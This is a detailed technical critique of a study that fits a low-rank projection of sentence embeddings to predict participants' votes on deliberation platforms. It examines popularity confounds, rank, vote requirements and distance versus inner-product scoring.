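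With so few people, average accuracy depends heavily on who happens to take part. If accuracy varied between participants with a standard deviation of 15 points, an invented but plausible figure, the standard error of the average would be 1.6 points for 90 people and 7.5 points for four. The seed-to-seed deviation of 1.7 points for Brexit does not include this sampling error.

The result for a dataset can depend heavily on how its few test participants are weighted. The main results count each triplet within a dataset equally, while a separate analysis by Blair and colleagues gives every participant equal weight. For unmodified cosine similarity, weighting participants equally raises the Brexit figure from 56.4% to 69.9% and lowers the one for universal basic income from 69.2% to 55.0%. Both changes are about 14 points, more than the average gain from the projection, although the encoder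 and the number of test participants stay the same. The paper gives participant-weighted results and significance tests over the 442 test participants for the fine-tuned encoder, but not for the projection.

The Remesh dialogues give a steadier estimate, with 266 test participants spread almost evenly over three topics. The projection raises average accuracy on them from 65.6% to 72.9%. This gain of 7.3 percentage points is probably the best starting estimate for an organiser running a new dialogue with a few hundred people.

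### Could the map have learned which statements are popular?

The data is split by participant, so the votes used to fit the map also contain information about how popular the test statements are, and popularity alone can predict many votes.

Suppose that 80% of participants agree with a statement about repairing roads, 30% agree with one about raising a tax, and the two votes are independent. Only people who vote differently on the two statements produce triplets. Of all participants, 56% agree with only the roads statement (0.8 × 0.7) and 6% agree with only the tax statement (0.2 × 0.3). A scorer that ignores what participants wrote and ranks roads above the tax for everybody therefore gets 56 out of every 62 triplets right, or 90%.

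The ideal-point scorer can behave in much the same way. If the map sends all the anchors to roughly the same place, a statement's score depends almost entirely on its own distance from that place. The fit can then put popular statements near it and unpopular ones far away. In the first abortion survey, it would have to arrange only five points. Unmodified cosine similarity can't learn popularity this way because it doesn't use votes, so any accuracy the projection gains by learning which statements are popular counts toward the difference between 65.2% and 77.6%.

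Two simple baselines, neither of which is in the paper, would show how much the map's accuracy depends on what participants wrote. A statement-only baseline scores each statement by the share of training participants who agreed with it. A shuffled-anchor baseline keeps the fitted map but replaces each test participant's text with someone else's text on the same topic. If accuracy hardly fell after the shuffle, the map would be making little use of what each participant wrote. A third test would hold out statements as well as people, so that the map has to score statements with no votes in the training data.

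The Bowling Green conversation gives some reason to suspect that popularity matters. According to *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report*, most of what people raised was uncontroversial, such as traffic, job training and government accountability, though some subjects, such as immigration, were divisive. If the 222 participants in the dataset voted as often as the average resident who took part, each statement received about 40 votes from them, enough to estimate its popularity fairly well.

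The Bowling Green anchors also contain little information. Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o classify a sample of the fine-tuned encoder's errors, and it attributed 73% of those from Bowling Green to anchors that gave too little indication of the person's views. Yet the projection improves on cosine similarity by 14.6 points in this dataset. Popularity is an obvious possible explanation for part of that gain. A short comment on one subject may also reveal a person's general outlook, which GPT-4o might well overlook but a map fitted to votes could pick up.

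With the Remesh data, the map has much less opportunity to memorise which statements are popular. In the campus-protest dialogue, the average statement has only about six votes, including those of the test participants, so the map has very little evidence about any single statement. It can still learn that certain kinds of statement are popular, such as moderate or carefully worded ones. The average gain in the three Remesh dialogues is half the gain in Bowling Green. Memorised popularity would produce this difference, but so would the far larger number of triplets from Bowling Green.

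Popularity is still a reasonable predictor, and Polis already uses it to fill in missing votes. But it needs no encoder and gives every participant the same prediction, whereas the reason to use text is to tell participants apart and to score new statements.

### Why hard triplets settle only part of this

Both rewrites in a hard triplet are new, so the map can't have memorised votes on them, and the simplest version of the popularity objection can't explain the 81.1%. But a scorer that ignores the anchor can still do well, because the agreeing text always takes the anchor's side. If 80% of the anchors on abortion favour legal abortion, so do 80% of the agreeing texts, and a scorer that always prefers the text favouring legal abortion gets 80% of the triplets right. On an evenly divided topic, a scorer that always prefers the same side would get 50%. The paper doesn't report how the anchors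 divide on any of its topics.

Writing style may offer a second shortcut. GPT-4o writes the agreeing text from scratch, but the opposing text keeps most of the participant's phrasing, including any clumsy wording. If voters on a platform tend to favour well-written statements, a map fitted to their votes could rank the agreeing text higher regardless of whose anchor is used. This shortcut seems least likely in the surveys, where a language model wrote all the rated statements.

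The campus-protest result is the hardest to explain in these ways. The projection gets 85.4% of the hard triplets right on this topic. To match that, a scorer that relied only on the majority stance would need about 85% of the anchors to be on the same side. Such a lopsided split is unlikely, because participants in that dialogue fell into groups that clearly preferred their own members' comments. The projection therefore probably uses the anchor on this topic. Repeating the test with shuffled anchors would show how much, and it would take little computation because the embeddings and projections already exist.

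### Ratings from 0 to 6

The survey ratings allow a finer test than triplets, which don't record the strength of a preference. For each rating, Blair and colleagues averaged the embeddings of everything the participant had written except the explanation of that rating. They then computed the cosine similarity between this average and the embedding of the rated statement. They compared the similarities with the ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

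| Survey | Ratings | Unmodified embedding | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first survey | 500 | 0.436 | 0.626 |
| Abortion, second survey | 1,000 | 0.415 | 0.721 |
| Chatbot personalisation | 1,100 | 0.254 | 0.331 |

The increase in the second abortion survey is impressive, but this test is easier than the one with triplets. It uses all 1,000 ratings that the survey's 100 participants gave to its ten statements. The 30 people in the test group gave at most 300 of these, so at least 700 came from people whose votes Blair's team used to fit the map or choose its settings. The same is true of at least 350 of the 500 ratings in the first survey. These correlations therefore partly measure how well the map reproduces data used to build it.

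The test also pools all the ratings in a survey, so a scorer could achieve a positive correlation without using what people wrote. If nearly everyone likes one of the ten statements and hardly anyone likes another, giving each statement its average rating would be enough. Computing the correlation across participants separately for each statement would remove this effect.

On the chatbot survey, the projection adds only 0.077, and the fine-tuned encoder does better, with 0.385. The projection's accuracy on hard triplets is also lowest on this survey. People may hold looser opinions about how a chatbot should adapt to its user than about abortion, with no single division that a projection could capture.

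Leaving out the explanation of the rating to be predicted is important because a text that begins by praising a statement makes the rating easy to guess. The paper describes this step for the correlations but not for the triplets, and in the second abortion survey every anchor is an explanation of some rating. If a participant's anchor includes their comments on the two statements in a triplet, the 85.5% for that survey overstates how well the map would do with an opinion written in advance. Cosine similarity would benefit from the same information.

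### Clusters of participants

Many uses of an opinion map require distances between people. To test these distances, Blair and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each Remesh participant's comments and divided the participants into 3, 5, 8 or 10 clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around shared centres. If the clusters reflect opinion, participants should have voted to agree with comments from their own cluster more often than with comments from outside it. The difference between the two agreement rates is called the lift. When the researchers assigned people to clusters at random, the lift stayed within half a point of zero.

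| Dialogue | Number of clusters | Lift, unmodified embedding (points) | Lift, projection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus protests | 3 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| | 5 | 6.4 | 11.5 |
| | 8 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| | 10 | 8.8 | 10.7 |
| Foreign intervention | 3 | 2.4 | 10.1 |
| | 5 | 6.4 | 11.4 |
| | 8 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| | 10 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Right to assemble | 3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| | 5 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| | 8 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
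| | 10 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

The average lift is 5.6 points with the unmodified embedding and 6.6 points with the projection. The difference of 1.0 point has a 95% interval from −1.3 to +3.1, so the data is compatible with no improvement or a small loss. The paper's discussion section describes the lift as significantly larger with the projection, but its appendix reports a p-value of 0.38 for the projection. The fine-tuned encoder does have a significant advantage, of 1.1 points with an interval from 0.4 to 1.8. The twelve comparisons also come from only three dialogues, so they are far from independent.

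With three or five clusters, the projection separates people by opinion much better than the unmodified embedding does. With eight, it barely separates them, and the lift falls from 11.4 points to 0.7. Blair's team report this drop without explaining it. One possible cause is that the projection stretches some directions so much that k-means uses the extra clusters for a few outlying participants. Even a tiny cluster would then lower the average lift considerably, because the average counts all clusters equally.

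The projection also has an advantage here that it would not have with new participants, because Blair's team clustered all the participants, including those whose votes were used to fit the projection, and measured agreement with votes from the same dialogue.

### Discussion groups and slates

Blair and colleagues suggest two main uses for such a map. One is to assign people to discussion groups. Organisers currently do this at random or balance the groups by demographics, but Blair and colleagues cite research finding that discussions go best when people disagree moderately. With a map of opinions, an organiser could spread positions evenly across the rooms or limit how far apart the opinions in one room are.

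Triplet accuracy is weak evidence for this use. A triplet compares the distances from one person to two statements, and a map can get these comparisons right while placing people badly in relation to one another, as a map that mostly reflected popularity would. The clustering test is much closer to the task, and the projection has no reliable advantage on it. The unmodified embeddings would have worked better for sorting the foreign-intervention participants into eight or ten opinion groups.

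The second use is to choose a slate, a short list of statements that together represent the participants. An organiser can minimise the total distance on the map from participants to their nearest statement, minimise the distance for whoever is worst off, or require that any sufficiently large group of like-minded people gets a statement of its own. All of these compare distances across participants, whereas triplets compare them only within one participant's votes. Learned popularity could do particular harm here, because if the map places widely liked statements close to everyone, a slate of them will look representative even when it omits what a minority cares about most. Lequeu and colleagues found that vote accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a method preserves approval rates, which is another reason to check a slate against actual votes.

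Blair's team considers such embeddings suitable for making sense of a debate and bringing out diverse views, but warns against treating them as a perfect representation of anyone's considered judgment or basing binding decisions on them. Choosing which statements to show a participant next falls well within those limits, because the participant then votes on them and the platform no longer needs the prediction.

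## How many dimensions and how many votes does it need?

On average, the projection is most accurate with about 10 to 20 dimensions, and adding more makes little difference. With about 50 triplets from a topic, the projection overtakes an encoder fine-tuned without any votes from that topic, and accuracy stops rising at around 1,000 triplets. An organiser can't tell from these figures how many separate disagreements a topic contains, or how many people need to vote.

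### Accuracy at seven ranks

Blair and colleagues repeated the fit at seven ranks, from 1 to 100. The table gives the average accuracy over the eleven datasets, with the standard deviation over five random seeds. The third column compares the gain over cosine similarity with the gain at rank 20.

| Rank | Weights in L | Share of the rank-20 gain | Real votes | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
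| 1 | 768 | 40% | 70.1 ± 0.3% | 74.0 ± 0.4% |
| 2 | 1,536 | 62% | 72.9 ± 0.6% | 76.4 ± 0.8% |
| 5 | 3,840 | 82% | 75.4 ± 0.5% | 79.2 ± 0.4% |
| 10 | 7,680 | 96% | 77.1 ± 0.4% | 80.4 ± 0.6% |
| 20 | 15,360 | 100% | 77.6 ± 0.4% | 81.1 ± 0.5% |
| 50 | 38,400 | 96% | 77.1 ± 0.2% | 81.0 ± 0.5% |
| 100 | 76,800 | 98% | 77.3 ± 0.2% | 80.3 ± 0.4% |

A single dimension gets 70.1% of real triplets right, compared with 65.2% for cosine similarity and 68.6% for the fine-tuned encoder. At rank 1, every participant and every statement is a position on a line. This single dimension provides roughly three quarters of the total improvement on hard triplets, compared with 40% on real votes, probably because one axis can capture the reversal of a whole stance, while real votes often depend on different parts of a topic.

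Two dimensions are convenient for an organiser who wants to print the map, but accuracy is 4.7 points lower than with 20. The difference between 10 and 20 dimensions is only 0.5 points, about one standard deviation. Blair and colleagues don't explain why they chose 20 for their main results. If they chose it because it did best in this comparison, the published 77.6% is slightly too high, but probably by no more than half a point.

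A map with 76,800 weights doesn't overfit badly on a few thousand triplets, perhaps because the extra columns of L affect the scores only if the fit makes them large, and the validation group's votes help to select settings that prevent this. The standard deviation on real votes also falls from 0.4 to 0.2 at the two highest ranks, which may mean that the random starting values matter less when the map has more dimensions than it needs.

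### Why 20 dimensions don't mean 20 disagreements

The number of dimensions needed depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose, so the plateau does not show that public opinion on a typical topic has 10 or 20 dimensions. In the averages above, allowing a loss of one point gives 10 dimensions, and allowing a loss of five points gives 2. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, ran a similar search for linguistic features. They tried one rank after another to find the smallest subspace from which a linear classifier could still read a feature such as a word's part of speech, and the result of that search also depends on the accuracy loss allowed.

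The averages also combine topics that can't all need the same number of dimensions. In the first abortion survey, participants rated only five statements. Any five points lie in a flat space of at most four dimensions, just as any three points lie in a plane. Moving a participant straight up from a plane containing three statements adds the same amount to all three squared distances, so it changes neither the statements' order nor the differences between their scores. Likewise, with five statements in a 20-dimensional map, only four dimensions can affect how a participant ranks them. For any rank-20 map, some rank-4 map makes exactly the same predictions for this survey.

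The limit is five dimensions for the six statements in the chatbot survey and nine for the ten statements in the second abortion survey. Apart from differences in how well the fitting went, any real improvement between ranks 10 and 20 must therefore come from the eight Polis and Remesh datasets. Those datasets could differ greatly from one another, since a conversation about a whole city's problems presumably divides people in more ways than a conversation about the minimum wage does. Blair and colleagues report only average results for each rank.

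A map can also use fewer dimensions than its rank allows. Xu and Davenport point out that a fitted metric may leave out directions that matter little, giving it a lower rank than the true one. The participation ratio is a common way to count the dimensions in use. It is the square of the sum of the projected texts' variances along the principal axes, divided by the sum of the squared variances. If the variances are 10, 5 and 1 along three axes and 0.1 along each of the other 17, the ratio is 17.7² / 126.2, or about 2.5, so this rank-20 map behaves much like one with two or three dimensions. The paper doesn't report this ratio for the fitted maps, though it would be easy to compute.

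Some of the dimensions in use may store how popular each statement is instead of a disagreement. A topic with one real division might then need a second dimension for popularity.

The plateau also depends on the amount of data. A division of opinion that affects one vote in fifty is hard to find with a few thousand triplets, and trying to fit it may capture noise instead. With ten times as many votes, the best rank could be higher.

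### Rankings that no small map can reproduce

Even with unlimited votes, a map with few dimensions can't represent every set of preferences. For example, no arrangement on a line can produce the cyclic rankings from the Bradley-Terry example, where three participants rank the statements ABC, BCA and CAB. One statement has to lie between the other two, and nobody can be farther from the middle statement than from both of the others, so nobody ranks it last. But each of A, B and C comes last for one participant. In two dimensions, the statements can go at the corners of a triangle, with each participant near their favourite and slightly towards their second choice.

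The example extends to any size. The statements are arranged in a circle, and each participant's ranking starts at a different statement and goes round in the same direction. With 22 participants and 22 statements, no map of 20 or fewer dimensions can reproduce all the rankings. Thorburn and colleagues (2023), in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, credit this result to Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2007). They also proved that if the number of dimensions is at least two less than both the number of people and the number of options, some set of rankings doesn't fit. With the 298 participants and 1,011 statements in the campus-protest dialogue, a map would therefore need at least 297 dimensions to be sure of fitting any set of rankings.

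To see whether such cases are rare, Thorburn and colleagues calculated how often the circular pattern occurs when every ranking is equally likely. Almost all sets of rankings contain it when the number of dimensions is small relative to the numbers of people and options. They also found that, in some cases, even the best possible map would get at least 7% of pairs the wrong way round on a new random ranking.

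Real opinions are far from random. People who agree on one question about abortion usually agree on others, and a map with few dimensions exploits that regularity. Thorburn and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how their bounds would change under a more realistic distribution. A map can also fit the sparse votes on Polis and Remesh much more easily than complete rankings.

The rank-20 map gets about 22% of real triplets wrong. If a shortage of dimensions caused many of these errors, raising the rank to 100 should correct some of them, but accuracy stays the same. This doesn't rule out a shortage, because the extra dimensions might correct some errors while overfitting causes others. Still, uninformative anchors, careless votes and the restriction to a linear map seem more likely causes of the errors.

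Straight-line distance may also be the wrong model. Thorburn and colleagues cite an analysis by Henry and Mourifié (2013) suggesting that it is inconsistent with real voting data, and several papers that prefer city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis. Peters (2017) proved that deciding whether a set of rankings fits into a given number of dimensions is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large set.

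### What 50 triplets amount to

Blair and colleagues tested how many votes the map needs by fixing the rank at 20 and varying the number of triplets used for fitting. Averaged over the datasets, the projection overtakes the fine-tuned encoder at about 50 triplets. At that point it gains 3.4 points over cosine similarity, a little over a quarter of its gain with all the votes. Accuracy stops improving by about 1,000 triplets.

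Some of this levelling off may reflect a lack of data. The first abortion survey has only 846 triplets, including those in the test group. The chatbot survey and the Seattle conversation have about 1,100 each, of which perhaps 800 remain after removing the test participants. The curve for these three datasets probably ends before 1,000, so they can't show whether more votes would help.

The number of triplets is also a poor guide to the number of participants:

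| Dataset | Average triplets per participant | Participants needed for 1,000 triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first survey | 8.5 | 118 (the survey had 100) |
| Campus protests | 74 | 14 |
| Brexit | 224 | 4 or 5 |
| Canadian electoral reform | 1,019 | 1 |
| Bowling Green | 6,141 | a sixth of one |

Triplets from the same person are largely redundant. 60 agreements and 40 disagreements produce 2,400 triplets, but these all come from 100 yes-or-no answers. If one of the agreements was entered by mistake, 40 triplets are wrong. The map's margins are also redundant, because each is the difference between two scores, and 99 such differences determine all 2,400. If a participant has written only one text, all their triplets use the same anchor, so even a thousand of them provide almost no information about how other people express the same opinion.

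A significance test that treats triplets as independent can therefore give a p-value that is far too small. When Blair and colleagues compared the fine-tuned encoder with the unmodified one on Bowling Green, a test on individual triplets gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁸, while a test on the 67 participants gave 0.03. Part of the difference comes from weighting, because the fine-tuned encoder gains 7.5 points when triplets count equally but only 0.7 when participants do.

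How the 50 triplets were chosen therefore matters a great deal, but the paper doesn't explain it. If Blair and colleagues drew them at random from all the training triplets, most of the 50 in a Remesh dialogue would come from different people. Collecting them from scratch would take up to 50 participants with two votes each. A single participant who agreed with five statements and disagreed with ten would also produce 50 triplets, but a map fitted to them would probably be much worse. Choosing the settings also takes votes, which come from the validation group. An organiser would learn more from a curve plotted by adding whole participants one at a time and counting every vote, including those used for validation.

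In the surveys, 50 triplets may be enough mainly because there is little to learn. Five statements form ten pairs, so 50 triplets compare each pair about five times, which is often enough to tell which statements are popular. In the campus-protest dialogue, 50 triplets include at most 100 of the 1,011 statements, and the map has to generalise to the rest. A quick gain there would be better evidence that a few votes can reveal a direction of opinion.

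### Learning the map when people's positions are unknown

Mathematicians have studied a harder version of this problem, in which neither the map nor anyone's ideal point is known. The only data is which of two items each person prefers. Xu and Davenport were the first to estimate the map and a single person's ideal point together. In simulations with 100 items and up to ten dimensions, the estimation errors fell rapidly as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 500. They also tested the method on 88 applicants to a PhD programme, whom the department had scored for admission. It identified over 80% of the top 11 from less than 20% of the possible comparisons. They gave no guarantee of how many comparisons are enough.

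Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, supplied such guarantees for many people who share a map. The core of their argument is a count of unknowns. In d dimensions, the matrix M that defines distances has d(d+1)/2 distinct entries, and each person's ideal point has d coordinates. With K people, the total is

d(d+1)/2 + dK

Each comparison gives at most one equation, even if people could report exactly how much closer one item is than the other. For the 768 dimensions of sentence-T5-XL, one person alone would need to make 296,064 comparisons. If the 298 people in the campus-protest dialogue shared the map, each would need to make about 1,759. With more people, the number per person falls towards 768, which is how many comparisons it takes to find that person's own ideal point. Sharing the map thus reduces the comparisons per person from the order of d² to the order of d.

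Even the reduced number of votes is far more than participants on a deliberation platform can be asked to cast. Participants in the campus-protest dialogue cast about 20 votes each. Canal and colleagues also show that recovering M exactly requires more than d(d+1)/2 different items, or about 296,000 statements here.

A low rank greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed, because a rank-r map has only about dr unknowns and each ideal point matters only in r dimensions. Canal and colleagues proved that the number needed then grows in proportion to dr + Kr when the number of people is at least of the order of d², and they expect this to hold with fewer people. For rank 20 and 298 people, dr + Kr is 21,320, or about 72 per person. This figure leaves out the constants, so the real requirement could be several times larger or smaller.

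They also tested whether people share a map, using the colour preferences of 48 people who had compared every pair of 37 colours. A shared map predicted choices slightly better than a separate map for each person when it had fewer than 20 comparisons per person, but separate maps did better with many more. People therefore seem to weigh the features of colours somewhat differently, but modelling those differences only improves predictions when there is a lot of data. On a deliberation platform with 20 votes per person and far more dimensions, a shared map is almost certainly the better choice.

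More participants don't make up for too few votes from each. Wang, So and Korlakai Vinayak proved in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) that if each person makes d or fewer comparisons, the answers generally provide no information about M, even with infinitely many people and exact numerical answers. For any M, each person's ideal point can be placed to explain all of that person's answers. Each new participant adds data but also d new unknowns, which are enough to fit that data.

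The proof assumes that the items have no special structure, but Wang and colleagues show that the method can work when they do. If many items lie in a subspace of r dimensions, r + 1 comparisons per person are enough to learn the distances within it, given enough people. Learning several such subspaces and combining them can recover all of M. In a simulation with ten dimensions and items on 80 lines, two comparisons per person gave good results. It is not known whether the statements in a real conversation form such groups, though statements about the same proposal might come close.

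The theorem covers maps that use all d dimensions, but a similar count applies to a rank-20 map. An ideal point in 20 dimensions can generally be placed to fit any 20 comparisons, so a person's comparisons only start to test the map at the 21st. Twenty votes yield at most 19 independent comparisons, so if the campus-protest participants had written nothing, the average participant's votes would have provided little or no information about the map.

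### Reading the position from the text

The projection avoids this problem because each participant's ideal point comes from their anchor. With the embeddings written as a, p and n, the margin from the fitting procedure can be rearranged as

m = (p − n)ᵀ M (2a − p − n)

The three embeddings are known, so M is the only unknown. If the model gets a triplet wrong, the fit can't move the participant to correct the error and has to change M. As Wang and colleagues note, when the ideal points are known, the problem becomes ordinary metric learning from triplets, in which people judge which of two items is closer to a third.

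Each person then no longer needs to make a minimum number of comparisons. A participant who has agreed with one statement and disagreed with another already provides useful evidence. The number of unknowns doesn't depend on how many people vote. A rank-20 map has 15,170 after discounting rotations.

That is still about 15 times the 1,000 triplets at which accuracy levels off, so the votes can't have determined the whole map. The map can still predict well, but a newcomer's position can then depend on parts of it that the votes didn't determine, as in the Seattle data. Even if accuracy is good after 1,000 triplets, another 1,000 might not produce the same map.

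The drawback is that if a vague or misleading comment puts a participant in the wrong position, their own votes can't correct it. A compromise would be to start each participant at the position given by their text and let their votes gradually move them. The text would almost entirely determine a participant's position after two votes but hardly affect it after two hundred. Blair and colleagues did not test such a model, but the most active Polis participants cast enough votes to make it worth trying.

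## Should agreement be scored by distance or by inner product?

Squared distance and the inner product predict real votes about equally well. Distance orders 77.6% of real triplets correctly and the inner product 77.9%, a gap no larger than the variation between random seeds. But distance is almost eight points more accurate on hard triplets. An organiser who wants to group participants or choose a slate needs a distance anyway.

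### One extra term

Write z(x) for the position of a text after projection, Lᵀψ(x). Multiplying out the squared distance between an anchor a and a statement x gives

−‖z(a) − z(x)‖² = 2⟨z(a), z(x)⟩ − ‖z(x)‖² − ‖z(a)‖²

The inner-product scorer uses only ⟨z(a), z(x)⟩. The last term on the right depends on the anchor alone, so it is the same for every statement the participant compares and can't affect their order. The margin between a preferred statement p and a dispreferred statement n is therefore

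2⟨z(a), z(p) − z(n)⟩ + ‖z(n)‖² − ‖z(p)‖²

The factor of two doesn't affect the order either, and the fit can absorb it by multiplying all the weights in L by √2. That leaves the item-norm term, which is the difference between the two statements' squared lengths.

Before projection, every embedding has length one, so this term is zero and the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. In the example about religion and law, cosines of 0.87 and 0.82 correspond to squared distances of 0.26 and 0.36, so both scorers put the opposing text first. Projection makes the lengths unequal. A text that says little about the topic's divisions ends up near the origin, while one that takes a strong position tends to end up far from it.

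On a one-dimensional map with a participant at 1, statements at 1 and 3 score 0 and −4 by negative squared distance, so the participant prefers the one at their own position. By inner product they score 1 and 3, so the participant prefers the more extreme one. A statement at 10 would score −81 by distance and 10 by inner product. Under the inner product, everyone to the right of zero ranks the statements from right to left, and everyone to the left of zero ranks them in reverse. The inner product can represent someone who prefers a stronger version of what they wrote, which the distance-based ideal-point scorer can't.

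### Proximity and direction in elections

Political scientists have argued over this term for decades. In the traditional model, called proximity voting, people vote for the candidate nearest to them. Rabinowitz and Macdonald proposed a directional model in 1989, in which people favour candidates on their own side of a neutral point, and favour them more the further out they stand. Lewis and King (1999), in *No Evidence on Directional vs. Proximity Voting*, illustrate the difference with five US senators and a voter slightly left of centre. The proximity model ranks the moderate Olympia Snowe first for this voter and Edward Kennedy fourth, while the directional model ranks Kennedy first because he is the most liberal. Rabinowitz and Macdonald also exclude candidates outside a "region of acceptability", so that their model doesn't predict strong support for extremists. An encoder with embeddings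 of length one has a crude version of this limit, since no projected text can lie further out than the map's largest stretch factor.

Lewis and King wrote both models as special cases of one formula. For a voter at v and a candidate at c, the voter's utility is

α − β₁v² − β₂c² + 2β₃vc

The proximity model requires all three β weights to be equal and positive, and the directional model requires β₁ and β₂ to be zero. β₂ is the weight on the candidate's squared position, so it plays exactly the part of the item-norm term. Lewis and King estimated the weights from the 1989 Norwegian Election Study, with 8,833 ratings of seven parties. Dividing β₂ by β₃ gives a ratio that should be 1 under proximity voting and 0 under directional voting:

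| Issue | Weight on squared party position (β₂) | Weight on the product (β₃) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right scale | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| Agriculture | 0.28 | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| Environment | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| Immigration | 0.29 | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| Alcohol | 0.28 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| Health | −0.23 | 0.23 | −1.0 |

Neither model fits, and the estimates also depend on how the researcher measures the parties' positions. Supporters of the directional model worry that people place parties they like close to themselves, so they use each party's average placement instead of each person's own. When Lewis and King used average placements, the estimates of β₂ ranged from −1.47 to 2.78. They concluded that researchers couldn't use the data to decide between the models, and that each side had reached its result through untested assumptions.

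In *Candidate Positioning and Voter Choice*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2008) likewise argued that existing data and methods couldn't show how common each kind of voting was, despite more than 50 articles using data from over 20 countries. They considered a third possibility, discounting, in which voters expect politicians to achieve only part of what they promise. A voter who wants a change of size 1 and expects half of any promise to come true should vote for someone who promises 2.

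Discounting corresponds to a scorer between distance and the inner product. Give the item-norm term a weight γ between 0 and 1:

2⟨z(a), z(x)⟩ − γ‖z(x)‖²

This ranks statements by their distance from z(a)/γ. With γ = 1, the participant's ideal point is their own text. With γ = 0.5, it is twice as far from the origin, so a participant at 1 has an ideal point at 2 and is indifferent between the statements at 1 and 3. As γ approaches 0, the ideal point moves to infinity and the ranking becomes the inner-product ranking. An organiser could choose γ with the validation votes, though this adds a setting to tune.

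Evidence on actual voters remains mixed. *Representation in Congressional Campaigns* reports evidence for discounting or directional voting in US Senate elections. Bølstad and Dinas argue that people give extra credit to every party on their own side and use proximity mainly to choose among those parties. Neither the distance nor the inner product includes this jump in support at the centre. Kropko and Banda's survey experiment in *Issue Scales, Information Cues, and the Proximity and Directional Models* found that the way a candidate's position is described can prompt people to use one rule or the other. The same could easily happen on a deliberation platform, where people may judge a slogan by one rule and a detailed proposal by the other.

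### The ablation

Blair and colleagues fitted four versions of the scorer to the same frozen embeddings, with the same loss, the same participant split and five random seeds. A nonlinear version did worse than the ideal-point scorer on both real votes and hard triplets. Of the other two versions, which both keep the map linear, one replaces the distance with the inner product and the other keeps the distance but uses separate maps for anchors and statements.

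| Scorer | Real votes | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, one shared map | 77.6 ± 0.4% | 81.1 ± 0.5% |
| Distance, separate maps | 77.0 ± 0.2% | 73.7 ± 0.4% |
| Inner product, one shared map | 77.9 ± 0.3% | 73.3 ± 0.2% |

Using separate maps for anchors and statements did not improve results on real votes. The idea is reasonable when people wrote the anchors and a language model wrote the statements, as in the abortion surveys, because a second map could correct for the difference in style. But it doubles the number of weights to 30,720, and a statement identical to the participant's own text no longer has to get the top score.

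The tie on real votes doesn't show which rule participants follow. Lewis and King point out that the comparison between proximity and direction depends on which dimensions voters use, and here each scorer learns its own dimensions. The inner-product map may have learned directions in which people prefer stronger statements, and the distance map may have learned other directions in which they prefer statements close to their own position. So the result supports the ideal-point model less strongly than Blair and colleagues suggest when they present the comparison as a test of whether that model is justified.

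On hard triplets, the advantages of 7.8 and 7.4 points are far larger than the variation between seeds. The paper breaks down hard-triplet accuracy by dataset only for the distance scorer, so each topic's contribution to the gap is less clear. If four of Seattle's 13 hard triplets changed from right to wrong, the average over the eleven datasets would fall by 2.8 points, so a few small conversations could account for part of the gap.

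An organiser who picked a scorer by accuracy on validation votes would have no reason to choose distance, and might well choose the inner product. The difference between the two scorers would appear only when wording stopped correlating with opinion. This could happen if a platform added machine-written summaries to a conversation, or if a campaign learned to phrase its proposals in its opponents' language.

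### Does the item norm measure quality?

Blair and colleagues suggest that the item-norm term may capture a statement's quality. The term lowers the score of any statement far from the origin, by the same amount for every participant. The fit could therefore place good statements near the origin and bad ones further away, and the inner-product scorer would lose this information.

If that were the main benefit, it should show up in real votes, where people do respond to quality. Removing the term costs nothing there. And for the term to help on hard triplets, the agreeing texts would have to lie closer to the origin than the opposing ones. The paper's own measurements show mostly the reverse. They come from one seed of the distance scorer on the unmodified encoder, and split the average margin on each dataset's hard triplets into its two parts:

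| Dataset | Inner-product part | Item-norm term | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first survey | 1.30 | −0.25 | 1.05 |
| Abortion, second survey | 1.96 | −0.54 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot personalisation | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Seattle minimum wage | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.01 |
| Bowling Green | 1.17 | −0.40 | 0.77 |
| Brexit | 0.56 | −0.02 | 0.54 |
| Canadian electoral reform | 1.16 | −0.02 | 1.14 |
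| Universal basic income | 1.11 | −0.18 | 0.93 |
| Campus protests | 1.79 | −0.27 | 1.52 |
| Foreign intervention | 2.17 | −0.71 | 1.46 |
| Right to assemble | 0.82 | −0.15 | 0.67 |

In nine of the eleven datasets, the item-norm term on average lowers the agreeing text's score relative to the opposing text's. Across all eleven, it cancels about a fifth of the inner-product part. The rewriting prompt may contribute to this. If GPT-4o often reversed a stance by weakening it, as in the prompt's example about renewable energy, the opposing texts would tend to lie nearer the origin.

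These averages aren't enough to choose between the two scores. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so a term with a negative average can still correct more triplets than it spoils. The split between the two parts also depends on the position of the origin. In the one-dimensional example, if the participant prefers the statement at 1 to the one at 3, the margin of 4 is the sum of an inner-product part of −4 and an item-norm term of 8. Moving all three points two units to the left changes the parts to 4 and 0 but leaves every distance the same. Nothing in the fit puts the origin at a neutral opinion, so measuring the lengths from the centre of the statements instead could change the signs in the table.

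The separate-map scorer provides better evidence against the quality explanation. It still uses a distance, so it has an item-norm term, yet it loses almost as much on hard triplets as the inner product does. The shared-map distance must therefore benefit from something that both alternatives lack.

### How the term shapes the map

The item-norm term may matter mainly during fitting, because it changes which weights reduce the loss. For example, in the worked example of a single gradient step, the first coordinate records stance, and the agreeing text's new wording uses the third coordinate instead of the second. After one step with the distance scorer, the weights were 0.66, 0.28 and 0.22.

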